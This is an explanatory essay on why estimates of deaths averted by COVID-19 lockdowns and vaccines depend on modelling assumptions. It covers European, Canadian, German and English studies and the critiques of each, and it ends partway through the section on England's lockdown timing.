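# Why counterfactual comparisons of COVID-19 policies depend on modelling choices and resist objective answers

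## What a counterfactual pandemic model is and what it has to assume

A counterfactual pandemic model simulates how an epidemic would have gone if some past fact had been different, such as the date of a lockdown or the supply of a vaccine. Researchers start from a real epidemic, change that fact, and calculate how many people would then have caught the virus and died. Governments, official inquiries and newspapers have used such calculations to judge COVID-19 policies. Well-known results include the estimates that England would have had 23,000 fewer deaths if it had locked down a week earlier, and that vaccination averted 14.4 million deaths worldwide in its first year.

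"Deaths averted" is an estimate of the deaths in the baseline, the alternative history used for comparison, minus the deaths with the policy. One of these two numbers comes from a simulation. If the policy really happened, death registers supply the deaths with the policy, more or less accurately, and a model has to estimate the baseline deaths. If it never happened, as with the earlier English lockdown, the real epidemic is the baseline and a model estimates the deaths with the policy.

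Many of the disputes concern restrictions, meaning government measures other than drugs and vaccines, such as closures and stay-at-home orders. Papers call these non-pharmaceutical interventions. Their effect is hard to isolate because people also cut their contacts without being ordered to, and this voluntary behaviour change tends to happen at about the same time as the orders.

### Scoring a forecast, judging a counterfactual

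*Infectious disease modeling for public health practice* (Brouwer, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2025) separates forecasting from scenario modelling, which projects an epidemic under stated assumptions. It rates models that simulate transmission as poor at forecasting and very good at scenarios. These ratings are compatible because the two tasks have different standards of failure. A forecast of next Friday's hospital admissions can be checked next Friday. A scenario has the form "if transmission stays as it is, then so many people will die", so it has not failed if transmission changes. A counterfactual starts from a condition that, by definition, did not occur, so no later event can refute it.

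A reply to a Canadian government study, *Counterfactuals of effects of vaccination and public health measures on COVID-19 cases* (2023), objects that models of the future can be tested, but nobody can show a counterfactual to be right or wrong. *What Lessons can Be Learned From the Management of the COVID-19 Pandemic?* (2025) complains that modellers projected what would happen without the proposed policies and typically did not project what would happen with them. The projection with the policies was the one that somebody could have checked. The complaint seems fair, but even an accurate projection would be limited evidence for a counterfactual. *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (Memon, Su and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can predict well in the short term while resting on wrong structural assumptions. Suppose infections fall because of a stay-at-home order in one model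 and because of fear in another. The two models will forecast equally well as long as orders and fear rise and fall together, but they will give very different death tolls for a scenario without the order.

The climate economist Gary Yohe and three colleagues defended counterfactual pandemic modelling in Scientific American's *Counterfactual Experiments Are Crucial but Easy to Misunderstand* (2020). Climate researchers run their models with and without greenhouse gas emissions to estimate how much warming humans have caused, and Yohe and colleagues see the pandemic studies as the same standard procedure. The comparison is a reasonable defence of the method, but it helps less with a difficulty that atmospheric physics doesn't share, which is that the outcome of an epidemic depends on what frightened people would have done. Researchers can judge a counterfactual only by indirect evidence about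 its parts. *An Integrated Framework for Process-Driven Model Construction in Disease Ecology* (2017) states that changing the circumstances inside a model is informative to the extent that the model represents the mechanisms at work in the world.

### Fit, change, rerun, subtract

The central quantity in these models is the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people one infected person infects. The epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. Since R falls as people become immune or see less of each other, modellers write Rt for its value at time t and R0 for its value at the start, when nobody is immune. They use the infection fatality rate, the share of infected people who die, to relate infections, which mostly go unrecorded, to deaths, most of which are recorded.

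A pandemic model is a set of rules for how people pass from susceptible to infected to recovered or dead, with a transmission rate that sets how fast the virus spreads between them. The modeller first fits the model by adjusting the transmission rate until the simulated deaths match the recorded ones. Inferring infections from deaths requires assuming an infection fatality rate. If a city records 50 deaths in a week and the assumed fatality rate is 0.5%, then about 10,000 people caught the virus some three weeks before. (In their model of Michigan, Brouwer and colleagues take 6 days from infection to reported case and another 15 to death.) Other quantities can't be determined from the data alone either. For instance, reported cases alone cannot distinguish a large population at risk in which a small share of infections is reported from a small population in which a large share is.

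Next the modeller picks the date on which the two histories diverge and changes something. *The impact of long-term non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 epidemic dynamics and control* (2021) did this for Santa Clara County, California. It fitted the model up to 17 March 2020, when the county's shelter-in-place order took effect, and then ran it forward with the order starting that day, with the order starting a week later, and with testing and isolation added to the order from the first day. The version with testing assumed that isolation cuts a patient's infectious contacts by a further 80% if symptoms are severe and 70% if they are mild. The county's records could hardly have supplied those percentages, since testing there remained limited through the end of April.

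The modeller then reruns the model and subtracts one result from the other. In models with random events, two runs can differ by chance alone. *An agent-based model of COVID-19 in the food industry* (2025) therefore compares each run that includes an intervention with a matching baseline run, so that only the intervention separates them. Moderate physical distancing prevented 10.4 symptomatic infections on average, and 45 in the most favourable pair. Even when nothing else differs within a pair, the estimated effect of the same measure varies from pair to pair.

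A study of Germany in 2021 shows the whole procedure, including its weakest joint. Schulte, Leithäuser and Mohring (2026), in *Estimating the effect of self-protection on transmission dynamics*, write the transmission rate as a product:

transmission(t) = constant × season(t) × restrictions(t) × self-protection(t)

The paper calls voluntary behaviour change self-protection. The data on cases and intensive care reveal only the product of the restrictions and self-protection factors, as the paper acknowledges, so the model separates them by giving them different shapes. The restrictions factor may jump on the dates when the rules changed and stays flat in between. The self-protection factor follows one fixed curve throughout the year, lowering transmission as reported intensive-care occupancy rises. After the model was fitted to four German states, the year was rerun with the restrictions factor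 set to 1, which switches the restrictions off. This produced infections orders of magnitude above the real ones. Switching off self-protection instead had a similar result, and the paper concludes that neither would have been enough alone.

They also warn against relying on the exact numbers. In the run without self-protection, every restriction keeps its historical strength while infections soar, but no government would have left the restrictions unchanged. In the run without restrictions, the self-protection curve has to extend to levels of occupancy that Germany never reached. The caution could go further, because the separation of the two factors depends on the shapes they chose. If an announcement frightened people into staying at home on the day the rules changed, the fit would attribute that effect to the rules. "No restrictions" also means a return to the constant in the formula,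 which they could not estimate from the fit. They derived it from a pre-pandemic survey of contacts and an estimate of how often a contact leads to infection.

### A world identical except for the policy

*Conceptual lessons for containing an epidemic of questionable COVID-19 counterfactual comparisons* (Jonathan Fuller, 2021) gives the standard philosophical account of what a modeller is trying to describe in such a run. An intervention causes an outcome if the outcome differs between two scenarios whose only other difference is the intervention. Philosophers sometimes picture the counterfactual scenario as a world identical to ours except that the intervention has been "miraculously altered".

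The picture comes from a theory of the late 1960s and early 1970s, usually credited to the philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), the theory holds that "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when C happens in the worlds most similar to ours among those where A happens. This explains why adding a detail can reverse a counterfactual. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" may be true while "if I had struck this match in a room without oxygen, it would have lit" is false, because the two sentences are about different worlds.

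"Had there been no lockdown" has the same problem, only worse. A lockdown works by changing people's movements, so a model that removes the order of March 2020 has to change those movements too. If it left the streets as empty as they were, the same people would meet each other, and the lockdown would have had no effect on infections. The model therefore has to assume how people would have behaved without the order. They might have gone back to their habits of 2019, stayed home as much as they did in the days just before the order, or been unworried at first and become frightened when the hospitals filled. Each of these is a world without a lockdown, and none is obviously the most similar to ours.

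Stalnaker held that there is always a single most similar world, while Lewis allowed several to tie. Suppose that several no-lockdown worlds are equally close, and that more than 4,000 people die in some of them and fewer in others. On Lewis's account, it is then false that more than 4,000 would have died, and also false that 4,000 or fewer would have. Stalnaker's account makes one of the two claims true but gives no way to identify the most similar world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both men acknowledged that the similarity analysis is incomplete.

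Some causal questions can still be answered. Harvard and Winsberg (2021), in *Causal Inference, Moral Intuition, and Modeling in a Pandemic*, discuss the August 2020 motorcycle rally at Sturgis, South Dakota, to which one group of researchers attributed 266,796 cases of COVID-19. The rally surely caused infections, since crowds spent days together in bars. How many it caused depends on what the riders would have done had the authorities cancelled it. They might have met in private houses instead. Harvard and Winsberg make the same distinction for lockdowns. Fewer contacts must mean fewer infections in any model, but nobody can answer "How much infection does lockdown prevent compared to X?" without specifying X.

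### One policy and three death tolls

A small example shows how much can depend on X. A city of a million people imposes restrictions during an epidemic with an infection fatality rate of 0.5%, and 500 people have died by the time the epidemic ends. At that fatality rate, 500 deaths mean 100,000 infections, a tenth of the city.

For the city without restrictions there is a textbook formula, the final-size equation:

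z = 1 − exp(−Rz)

Here z is the share of the population that has caught the virus by the end of the epidemic. If each infected person makes R infectious contacts, there are Rz such contacts per inhabitant. If the contacts fall at random, the chance of receiving none is exp(−Rz). The people who receive none are those who escape infection, so this chance equals 1 − z. The equation assumes that nobody is immune at the start, that infection gives lasting immunity, and that behaviour stays the same throughout.

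| What people would have done without the policy | R | Share infected | Deaths without the policy | Deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carried on as before | 3 | 94% | about 4,700 | about 4,200 |
| Halved their contacts | 1.5 | 58% | 2,910 | 2,410 |
| Cut their contacts by nearly two-thirds | 1.1 | 18% | 880 | 380 |

The virus, the policy and the 500 deaths are the same in every row, but the number of deaths averted differs by a factor of eleven. If R were about 1.05, that number would be zero, because 500 people would also have died with voluntary behaviour change alone.

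The fatality rate matters as well. Doubling it to 1% raises the top row to about 9,400 deaths, of which the policy averted 8,900. But antibody surveys can help narrow down the fatality rate by showing how many people have caught the virus. Evidence on how the city would have behaved without the order is weaker. Researchers can look at how far people had already cut their contacts before the order, or at a neighbouring city that never issued one, but they then have to argue about how closely either resembles what would have happened.

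### What else the modeller has to supply

The example holds R constant, but R changes in every real population. Serious models therefore separate fixed inputs, which the modeller sets in advance, from responding variables, which change as the simulated epidemic changes. Much of the argument over particular studies is about which quantities should be fixed and which should respond. Nearly all of these models share three assumptions.

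A counterfactual model has to assume a level of restrictions. A scenario without a lockdown may still include school closures or a ban on large events, and a scenario with an earlier lockdown needs a date for its end. *An epidemic model for SARS-CoV-2 with self-adaptive containment measures* (2022) treats restrictions as a variable that tightens and loosens in response to the epidemic, and describes this as crucial for counterfactuals. If a vaccine arrives sooner in this kind of model, the government may reopen sooner, so part of the benefit appears as fewer restrictions instead of fewer deaths. If restrictions are fixed at their historical level, the whole benefit appears as fewer deaths.

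A modeller also has to assume who would have had access to vaccines, how many doses they would have had and by when. This assumption is often a coverage target, which is a share of the population to vaccinate by a set date. The estimate of deaths averted also depends on whether the model includes only the direct protection of vaccinated people or also the indirect protection that others get because the virus spreads less. Leaving out indirect protection usually lowers the estimate.

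A counterfactual model also has to make assumptions about variants, which are mutated forms of the virus that differ in spread, severity or ability to escape immunity. More infections give the virus more chances to mutate, so a world with a much larger epidemic in 2020 might not have had the same variants in 2021, and nobody knows which it would have had. The simplest assumption is that the historical variants arrive on their historical dates. Schulte and colleagues keep the real Alpha and Delta variants in their reruns of the German year, and Delta then causes a smaller wave than Alpha because the enormous simulated Alpha wave has already left much of the population immune. This reasoning is sound within the model, but Delta might not have followed Alpha in such a world.

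The estimate also depends on two further choices, the first of which is the end date. If the city lifts its restrictions after its 500 deaths, no vaccine exists, and everyone returns to old habits with R at 3, there will be a second wave, because nine-tenths of the inhabitants are still susceptible. Total deaths then reach about 4,620, and the policy has averted some 80 deaths instead of 4,200. If a vaccine arrives before the second wave, most of the 4,200 deaths remain averted. A study that stops at the end of the first wave would give the same estimate in both cases, and several early studies stopped very soon. Scientific American reports a calculation by researchers at Columbia University that American restrictions one week earlier could have saved about 35,000 lives through 3 May 2020. It also reports an estimate by Solomon Hsiang and colleagues that measures in six countries had "prevented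 or delayed" as many as 62 million confirmed cases through the first week of April. The words "or delayed" allow for cases that would still occur later, but newspapers tend to omit such qualifications.

Researchers still dispute which end date to use when judging Sweden, which imposed no lockdown in the spring of 2020. Five studies found that a lockdown in early 2020 would have cut Swedish deaths substantially. They used the synthetic control method, which estimates what would have happened in Sweden under a lockdown from a weighted mixture of other countries. *A Critique of Synthetic Control Method Studies on Covid-19 Policy* (2026) attributes the large reductions to statistical bias, and points out that Sweden's excess mortality (deaths from all causes above the number expected in a normal period) was lower over 2020–2021 than in most of Europe. The critique may be right about the bias,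 but the two findings do not contradict each other as they stand, because a lockdown could have saved lives in the spring even if Sweden, for other reasons, did well over the two years.

The last choice is which outcome to count. Recorded COVID-19 deaths depend on who got a test and on what doctors wrote on death certificates. Excess deaths avoid that problem, but they include deaths from cancelled operations, and a mild flu season lowers them. *Assessing alternative indicators for Covid-19 policy evaluation, with a counterfactual for Sweden* (Latour, Peracchi and Spagnolo, 2022) runs the Swedish comparison with eight different measures. It finds that a lockdown would have had sizable effects within one week, whereas two earlier studies that counted positive tests had estimated a much longer delay.

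### What a credible interval covers

Published estimates usually come with a credible interval. If the model's assumptions are right, this range contains the true value with a stated probability, often 95%. In the example, suppose a modeller assumes that people would have halved their contacts, and the remaining uncertainty puts R between 1.45 and 1.55. Deaths averted then lie between about 2,240 and 2,570. This interval excludes both the 4,200 for the carefree city and the 380 for the very careful one. Better data on R would narrow the interval further but would not correct a wrong assumption about contacts.

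Modellers produce these ranges by drawing many combinations of the uncertain quantities, keeping those that fit the data, running the model with each and reporting where most of the results fall, so an assumption that is the same in every run adds nothing to the width of the range. When modellers do vary an assumption, they choose how much. *Data-driven mechanistic framework with stratified immunity and effective transmissibility* (2024) builds scenarios from assumptions about transmission, variants and vaccination, and draws future transmission rates from within 15% of the projected value. Drawing from further away would have given a wider range of results from the same past data.

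Brouwer and colleagues applied their method to a past date, knowing what had happened next. They fitted their model to the six weeks of Michigan data before 5 April 2021 and projected four weeks ahead, assuming transmission stayed the same. The median projection was 14,200 reported cases a day, with a 95% interval from 4,600 to 30,700, wide enough to include both explosive growth and decline. Cutting transmission by a quarter lowered the median to 7,400. The cases Michigan later reported matched a run with 45% less transmission. Brouwer and colleagues advise modellers to state that the intervals exclude such changes in transmission and to present alternative scenarios beside the main one. This works well for a projection, because a few weeks later readers can see which scenario came closest, but no later data can show them this for a counterfactual.

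## Europe and Canada with no restrictions at all

The simplest baseline for judging restrictions is a country whose government imposes none and whose people behave as they did in 2019. It requires few assumptions, because R stays at its starting value until immunity slows the virus. It also leads to very high projected death tolls, and some of the most quoted estimates of lives saved by lockdowns use it.

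### Half a million deaths in Great Britain, three million in Europe

The COVID-19 Response Team at Imperial College London published Report 9 on 16 March 2020, a week before Britain locked down. The team projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain with no controls and no spontaneous change in behaviour. It assumed an R0 of 2.4, and 81% of the population caught the virus in its simulation. The final-size equation gives 88% for the same R0, but it leaves out the households, schools and workplaces in the Imperial model. The team called this scenario unlikely and used it as a baseline for comparing measures, and the projection became a counterfactual once the lockdown began.

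A team with several of the same members then looked back at the first wave in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues, 2020). They fitted a model to the deaths that 11 European countries had recorded by 4 May, when governments were starting to lift their lockdowns. These countries had 375 million inhabitants and 128,928 reported deaths, from which the team estimated 12 to 15 million infections. The team then reran the model with R held at its starting value, 3.8 on average. Compared with that run, the measures had averted 3.1 million deaths (95% credible interval 2.8 to 3.5 million). NIHR Imperial BRC's *Non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020) gives figures by country, including 470,000 deaths averted in the United Kingdom, 690,000 in France and 630,000 in Italy.

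A rough calculation gives a similar total. About 129,000 deaths among 12 to 15 million infected people is a fatality rate of roughly 1%. With R at 3.8, the final-size equation implies that 98% of the population would catch the virus, which makes about 3.7 million deaths over the whole epidemic. The model's total is somewhat lower, partly because it counts only deaths up to 4 May. So the 3.1 million depends on the starting value of R, the fatality rate and the assumption that R would have stayed constant, but not on the model's estimates of how much lockdowns reduced transmission.

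That assumption matters a great deal. Suppose Europeans had halved their contacts in March without any orders, bringing R down to 1.9. By the final-size equation, 77% of them would still have been infected eventually, but infections would have grown more slowly. If each round of infection takes about a week, one case leads to about 209 new cases in the fourth round when R is 3.8, and to 13 when R is 1.9. The toll by 4 May would probably have fallen by much more than half, and many of the remaining deaths would have come later in the year.

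Flaxman and colleagues called their run without measures "illustrative only". They wrote that it overstates deaths because R would have fallen somewhat even without government action, but also that it leaves out the extra deaths that overwhelmed hospitals would have caused. They then tried different assumptions about the time between infections and the time from symptoms to death, found broadly similar results, and judged the estimate plausible. They did not vary behaviour in those tests, so the similar results are not evidence about the assumption that R would not have fallen without government action.

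Little of the caution reached the public. In Imperial College London's *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths*, Seth Flaxman said it was "clear to us" that the measures had saved about 3.1 million lives. According to *The coronavirus response*, a critical account of pandemic modelling, the Belgian state reportedly cited the paper in legal proceedings as evidence that its policy had saved 120,000 people.

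### A model in which only governments can lower R

The paper also estimated what each measure had contributed. The model multiplies a country's starting R by a factor for every measure in force:

Rt = R0 × school closure × events ban × self-isolation × distancing advice × lockdown

A factor equals 1 until the measure begins and then drops to a fixed fraction, which the model estimates from the deaths. With one exception, the factors are the same in all 11 countries. R stays constant between the starting dates, so it can fall only on a day when a government acted. If people had been cutting their contacts gradually over a fortnight, the model would have to represent that decline as one or two sudden drops on the dates of the orders. Flaxman and colleagues list this as a limitation.

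Average R fell from 3.8 to 0.66, a drop of 82%. In the model, lockdown accounted for nearly all of this, cutting R by an estimated 81% (interval 75% to 87%). The model could not separate the effects of the other measures because most governments had introduced them within days of each other in March.

The exercise is only partly circular. The model assumes that government measures caused all of the fall in R, but the fall itself is a finding, because the recorded deaths require R to have dropped below 1. Studies based on French hospital records and German case reports found nearly the same values for that spring. Johns Hopkins' *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, a review of the paper, also called the estimate that the 11 countries had controlled their epidemics credible.

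Later in 2020, a group of critics, most of them in Sweden, reran the published code and showed in Nature how this assumption affected the results. Sweden was the only one of the 11 countries without a lockdown, yet its deaths also fell. The model could reproduce that decline only because it allowed one exception to the shared factors, an extra effect in each country for whichever measure came last. In Sweden that was the ban on public events, which the model estimated had cut R by 71%, compared with less than 2% in the other ten countries.

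The critics then changed which Swedish measure counted as the last. The choice was debatable because Sweden had limited gatherings to 500 people on 12 March and to 50 on 29 March, and had moved older students online while keeping schools open for younger children. Most of the estimated effect went to whichever measure came last. Lockdown came last in most of the other countries, so the critics suspected that its large estimated effect was also due to its place in the sequence. They accepted that the measures together had slowed the virus, and disputed only that anyone could measure the effect of each.

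Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020) published a reply in the same volume of Nature. In their original paper, they had already tested a model that let lockdown have an entirely separate effect in each country, and the effect remained large everywhere. This answers the suspicion that a few badly hit countries had produced the result for all of them. It does not settle the question of timing, because the model still assumes that each country's effect begins on the day of the order. Other researchers have since compared models of this type with altered versions of the same models.

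The Swedish result seriously weakens the claim that lockdown in particular reduced transmission. It doesn't change the 3.1 million estimate, because that run removes every measure at once, so it makes no difference how the model divided the effect among them. Sweden is still relevant to that estimate because it brought R below 1 without ordering people to stay at home, so some mixture of milder rules and private caution was enough there. It is hard to say how much caution contributed, because Sweden did have rules.

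### Caution without orders

The main rival explanation for the fall in R is that people changed their behaviour out of fear. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *What about that new paper estimating the effects of lockdowns etc?* (2021), describes two opposite reasons for a government to lock down. It may act because the virus is spreading and people are ignoring it, or because people are already keeping their children at home and an order would help them coordinate. The order changes behaviour a lot in the first case. In the second it may change little, and Gelman adds that it may also do little economic damage. By the same reasoning, a critic who attributes the fall in infections to fear should also attribute part of the fall in restaurant bookings to fear.

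In *Struggling to estimate the effects of policies on coronavirus outcomes*, Gelman gives New York's school closure as one example. He recalls that many parents were already withdrawing their children and many teachers did not plan to come in, so without the order the schools would have been open but partly empty. A model that compares closed schools with full ones therefore overstates the order's effect.

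Attempts to separate the effects of government orders from those of fear have settled little. Bendavid and colleagues, whose paper prompted Gelman's 2021 post, compared the growth of cases in eight countries that had closed businesses and ordered people to stay at home with growth in Sweden and South Korea, which had used milder measures. They found no clear additional benefit from the stricter measures. Flaxman replied on Gelman's blog that a noisy study's failure to detect an effect does not show that there is none, and that by then the effects of second and third lockdowns were visible "with the naked eye". Samir Bhatt, who worked with Flaxman on the Nature paper that gave the 3.1 million estimate, objected that growth in recorded cases meant different things in different countries, because South Korea had tested widely from the start while Britain in early March tested only suspected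 cases in hospital. But Bhatt also conceded that the difference between mandatory and voluntary measures was very important and still very hard to establish from the available data.

A study by Chernozhukov and colleagues tried to adjust for voluntary behaviour change in the first American wave and found that restrictions substantially reduced cases and deaths. Philippe Lemoine, a critic of lockdowns, reanalysed the study and reported, in a summary that Gelman posted, that the effects appeared and disappeared under reasonable changes to the model, and that a simpler version performed very badly on simulated data. He thinks the effects of lockdowns cannot be huge, because otherwise they would be much easier to see, whereas Flaxman thought they were easy to see. A sharp drop after an order shows that something changed at about that time, but governments tend to issue orders when hospitals are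 filling, which is also when people are most afraid.

R can also fall without orders or fear, because people differ in how many others they meet and how easily they catch the virus. Those most exposed tend to be infected first, and once they are immune, the people who can still catch the virus spread it less. *The SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic in High Income Countries Such as Canada*, a paper arguing against lockdowns, cites a model by Colombo and colleagues that allows for such differences and puts the lives saved at 132,400 instead of 3.1 million. The differences probably do lower the estimate, but a 23-fold reduction seems too large. Adding the deaths that did occur gives about 260,000 deaths without measures. At a fatality rate of 1%, this means that only 7% of the population would have caught the virus by 4 May in an unchecked epidemic. Flaxman and colleagues estimated that 8% of Belgians had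 been infected by then, and Belgium still had a severe second wave that autumn.

### Canada in eight versions

European estimates of this kind stopped in May 2020. Ogden, Turgeon and colleagues (2022) extended the analysis to 31 March 2022 for Canada in *Counterfactuals of effects of vaccination and public health measures on COVID-19 cases*. Most of them worked for the Public Health Agency of Canada, so this was a government body assessing its own country's response. They used an agent-based model, which simulates individuals, with 100,000 agents representing the Canadian population. They ran each of eight scenarios 100 times. The last column of the table below scales the median to a population of 38 million.

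| Restrictions | Vaccines | Deaths per 100,000 (95% of runs) | Deaths in Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in reality | As in reality | 48 (32–76) | 18,000 |
| None | None | 2,034 (1,938–2,115) | 773,000 |
| As in reality | None | 947 (563–1,301) | 360,000 |
| None | As in reality | 849 (803–899) | 323,000 |
| Lifted for good in July 2020 | As in reality | 583 (538–634) | 222,000 |
| Lifted for good in March 2021 | As in reality | 350 (182–603) | 133,000 |
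| Lifted for good in July 2021 | As in reality | 131 (101–163) | 50,000 |
| Lifted for good in November 2021 | As in reality | 70 (47–92) | 27,000 |

The abstract's figure of "almost a million deaths" without restrictions and with high vaccination is a generous rounding of 773,000. The text also contradicts the medians on lifting restrictions while few people were vaccinated. It describes lifting them in March 2021, as Alpha was arriving, as deadlier than lifting them in July 2020, before there was any vaccine, but the median is 350 deaths per 100,000 for March 2021 and 583 for July 2020.

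Variants enter the model from outside, in their historical order. The agency's working values for R0 rise from 2–3 for the original virus to 3.5 for Alpha, 5–7 for Delta and about 10 for Omicron, and the model gives vaccines a different effectiveness against each. In the run without restrictions or vaccines, a huge first wave passes through the country, immunity wanes, and Delta then causes a second huge wave. Adding vaccines eliminates the Delta wave and reduces deaths from 2,034 to 849 per 100,000. So more than half of the deaths in the worst case seem to depend on how later variants affect a population that has mostly had the original virus. Assuming that the variants arrive on schedule is easier to defend for Canada than for the whole world, since Alpha, Delta and Omicron all came to Canada from abroad and would presumably have come anyway. How much harm Delta would have done there is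 less certain, because it depends on how fast immunity from the first wave had faded.

In the worst case, there are about 204,000 infections per 100,000 people, an average of about two per person. About 1% of these infections are fatal, including second infections. In the run without vaccines, the restrictions end on the same date as they did in reality, although a government with no vaccine might well have kept them longer.

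### Testing the Canadian critique

Vickers, Hardie and colleagues (2023) replied in a commentary with the same title. Some of their objections concern the estimate of how many people would have died if governments had done nothing, and others concern the conclusion that restrictions and vaccines prevented a great many deaths. An objection could show that the estimate is wrong without refuting that conclusion.

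They argue that a fatality rate near 1% is too high, citing one estimate for Canada of 0.59% and another that fell from 0.54% in April 2020 to 0.35% by January 2021. Applying 0.35% to all the infections in the worst case lowers the toll from 773,000 to about 270,000. Counting only one infection per person, on the view that second infections are much milder, lowers it further to about 133,000. That is still more than three times the 38,783 deaths Canada had reported by April 2022, so the objection does not change the conclusion. And 0.35% may be too low for this scenario, because it comes from a period when hospitals could treat the patients who needed them.

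The commentary is less reliable elsewhere in the same argument. It gives the flu fatality rate used in the Canadian study as 0.4%, but Ogden and colleagues wrote 0.04%. The error makes COVID-19 look ten times closer to flu than they had claimed. The commentary also claims that early treatment with several drugs worked, based partly on papers about ivermectin, for which large randomised trials found no meaningful benefit. Finally, it objects that some people had immunity from older coronaviruses. That may be true, but estimated fatality rates among infected people already reflect any protection against dying that this immunity gave.

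A stronger objection is that the Canadian model assumes people live normally when there are no rules, even while 2% of the population dies. In the model, people reduce their contacts in proportion to an index of how strict the rules are. Vickers and colleagues cite research showing that fear alone changes behaviour quickly, often before any order. No comparable country came near the model's toll of 2,034 deaths per 100,000. By April 2022, Sweden, which had at first relied on voluntary efforts, had reported 183 deaths per 100,000, and the United States 292, the highest of the 12 countries the Canadian study compared. All 12 had some restrictions and vaccines, so none of them shows what happens when a country does nothing. But the model's toll is seven times the American figure, and much of that gap probably comes from assuming that nobody would react.

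Without restrictions, Canadians would have had to cut their contacts by 56% through caution alone, and keep that up until the vaccines came, to hold R at 1.1 against an R0 of 2.5. Ogden and colleagues report that transmission repeatedly started to rise again after the larger provinces lifted restrictions in the early summer of 2020. These rises are better evidence than anything in the simulation for their conclusion that there would have been "substantially more deaths", because they show that people's caution when hospitals were quiet was too weak to contain the virus. They don't support any particular number of deaths, since they don't show how cautious people would have become as the wards filled.

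Vickers and colleagues also compare the model with Canada's reported deaths. The run meant to reproduce reality has 48 deaths per 100,000, while Canada reported 98, well outside the model's range. Ogden and colleagues explain that they left out outbreaks in care homes, which would make their counterfactual tolls too low. The gap of 50 is small compared with the 2,034 deaths per 100,000 in the worst case, but it matters a great deal for the scenarios in which restrictions are lifted late. Lifting them in November 2021 adds 22 deaths per 100,000 in the model, less than half the gap, and the resulting total of 70 is lower than what Canada reported with its restrictions in place.

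The model seems to have too many infections as well as too few deaths. The same run has about 60 infections per 100 people by the end of March 2022, whereas the study reports signs of past infection in 23.7% of blood donors in mid-February. Donors are not typical Canadians, and infections continued after February, but these differences don't seem to explain the whole gap.

Some of the critique rests on disbelief. According to the commentary, 800,000 deaths would exceed Canada's losses per head in either world war or the 1918 influenza, and would have more than doubled deaths from all causes. It calls it "an amazing coincidence" that provinces acting at different times all kept mortality near its normal level. This could have happened without coincidence if each province tightened its rules when hospitals came under strain and relaxed them afterwards. But private caution that rose and fell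 with hospital admissions would have had a similar effect, so the pattern cannot show whether the rules or private caution was responsible.

The complaint that there was no sensitivity analysis is fair. The narrow range around the worst case, from 1,938 to 2,115, reflects differences between 100 runs of one model in which people ignore the epidemic.

### Caution that responds and restrictions that do not

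A model can let people react, but then it needs a rule for how much. In the German study of 2021, Schulte and colleagues made caution a responding variable with this formula for the self-protection factor:

self-protection(t) = 1 − η / (1 + exp(−δ(r(t) − ζ)))

Here r is the reported number of COVID-19 patients in intensive care per 100,000 inhabitants. When r is low, the factor is close to 1 and people behave normally. As r rises past the midpoint ζ, transmission falls with a steepness set by δ until the reduction levels off at η. At the highest occupancy each state reached, the fitted reduction ranged from 68% in Rhineland-Palatinate to 82% in Thuringia.

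The run without restrictions has to extend these curves beyond the recorded occupancy, and the state of Hesse shows how much the results depend on that extension. Hesse's fitted ceiling η is 99.5%, although the reduction at its highest recorded occupancy was only about 80%. In the simulation, people in Hesse can therefore become almost completely isolated, while in the other three states the reduction stops at 68% to 82%. Hesse was also the only state where caution alone partly controlled the simulated Alpha wave.

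The run without caution has the opposite defect, because its restrictions are a fixed input and so do not respond to the extra infections. Schulte and colleagues call this scenario "purely academic" but still defend the conclusion that neither mechanism was enough alone. They argue that this conclusion depends on the moment a simulated wave starts to outgrow the real one, when occupancy and restrictions are still close to what Germany experienced.

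This is a good answer to the worry about extending the curves, but the run that removes restrictions also depends on the constant that the researchers had to take from outside the fit, which they set at 2.788 per day. People in the model are infectious for five days, so each would infect about 14 others before any adjustment for the season or for isolating detected cases. The Canadian agency's figure for Alpha was 3.5. A reduction of 68% to 82% lowers 14 to between 4.5 and 2.5, so the epidemic grows, but it lowers 3.5 to between 1.1 and 0.6, so the epidemic may well shrink, at least outside winter. The finding that German caution could not have stopped the virus alone may therefore come largely from the constant. The run without caution doesn't have this problem, because the fit determines the constant and the restrictions factor together, but it still relies on having separated restrictions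 from caution correctly.

Mao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models*, replaced the formula with language models, which are AI systems that generate text. They gave the language models contact diaries that French people had kept before the pandemic, along with each week's rules and epidemic figures, and asked which contacts a person would keep. The answers determined transmission in an ordinary epidemic model, and in the projections, the hospital admissions it simulated became part of the next week's question. Keeping the rules of late October 2020 instead of imposing France's second lockdown produced 45.8% more simulated admissions over four weeks. Estimates of average daily contacts during that lockdown ranged from 3.98 to 5.83 across three language models. The researchers hid the dates and the name of the disease,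 but could not rule out that the language models had learned from their training data what the French did. When the researchers supplied the real policies, the projections were off by 21.7% on average after four weeks. Mao and colleagues state that this check does not establish the accuracy of any single counterfactual effect.

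## England locked down a week earlier

Moving a lockdown by a week changes history much less than removing it, so a model should need fewer assumptions about how people would have behaved. In England, the government advised people to work from home and avoid social contact on 16 March 2020, closed schools, pubs and restaurants on 20 March, and announced a lockdown on 23 March. In November 2025, the official UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have come a week earlier. It estimated that there would then have been about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reported that the delay "led to" the additional deaths.

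### From a journal article to an official finding

The figure comes from another Imperial College London model, which Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021) published as *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. They modelled each of England's seven health service regions, including its care homes and hospitals, and fitted the model to deaths, hospital admissions, bed occupancy, virus tests and antibody surveys. The model's transmission rate changes linearly between 12 dates, nearly all of which mark policy changes. The first three are 16 March, 23 March and 25 March, the day the lockdown took full effect.

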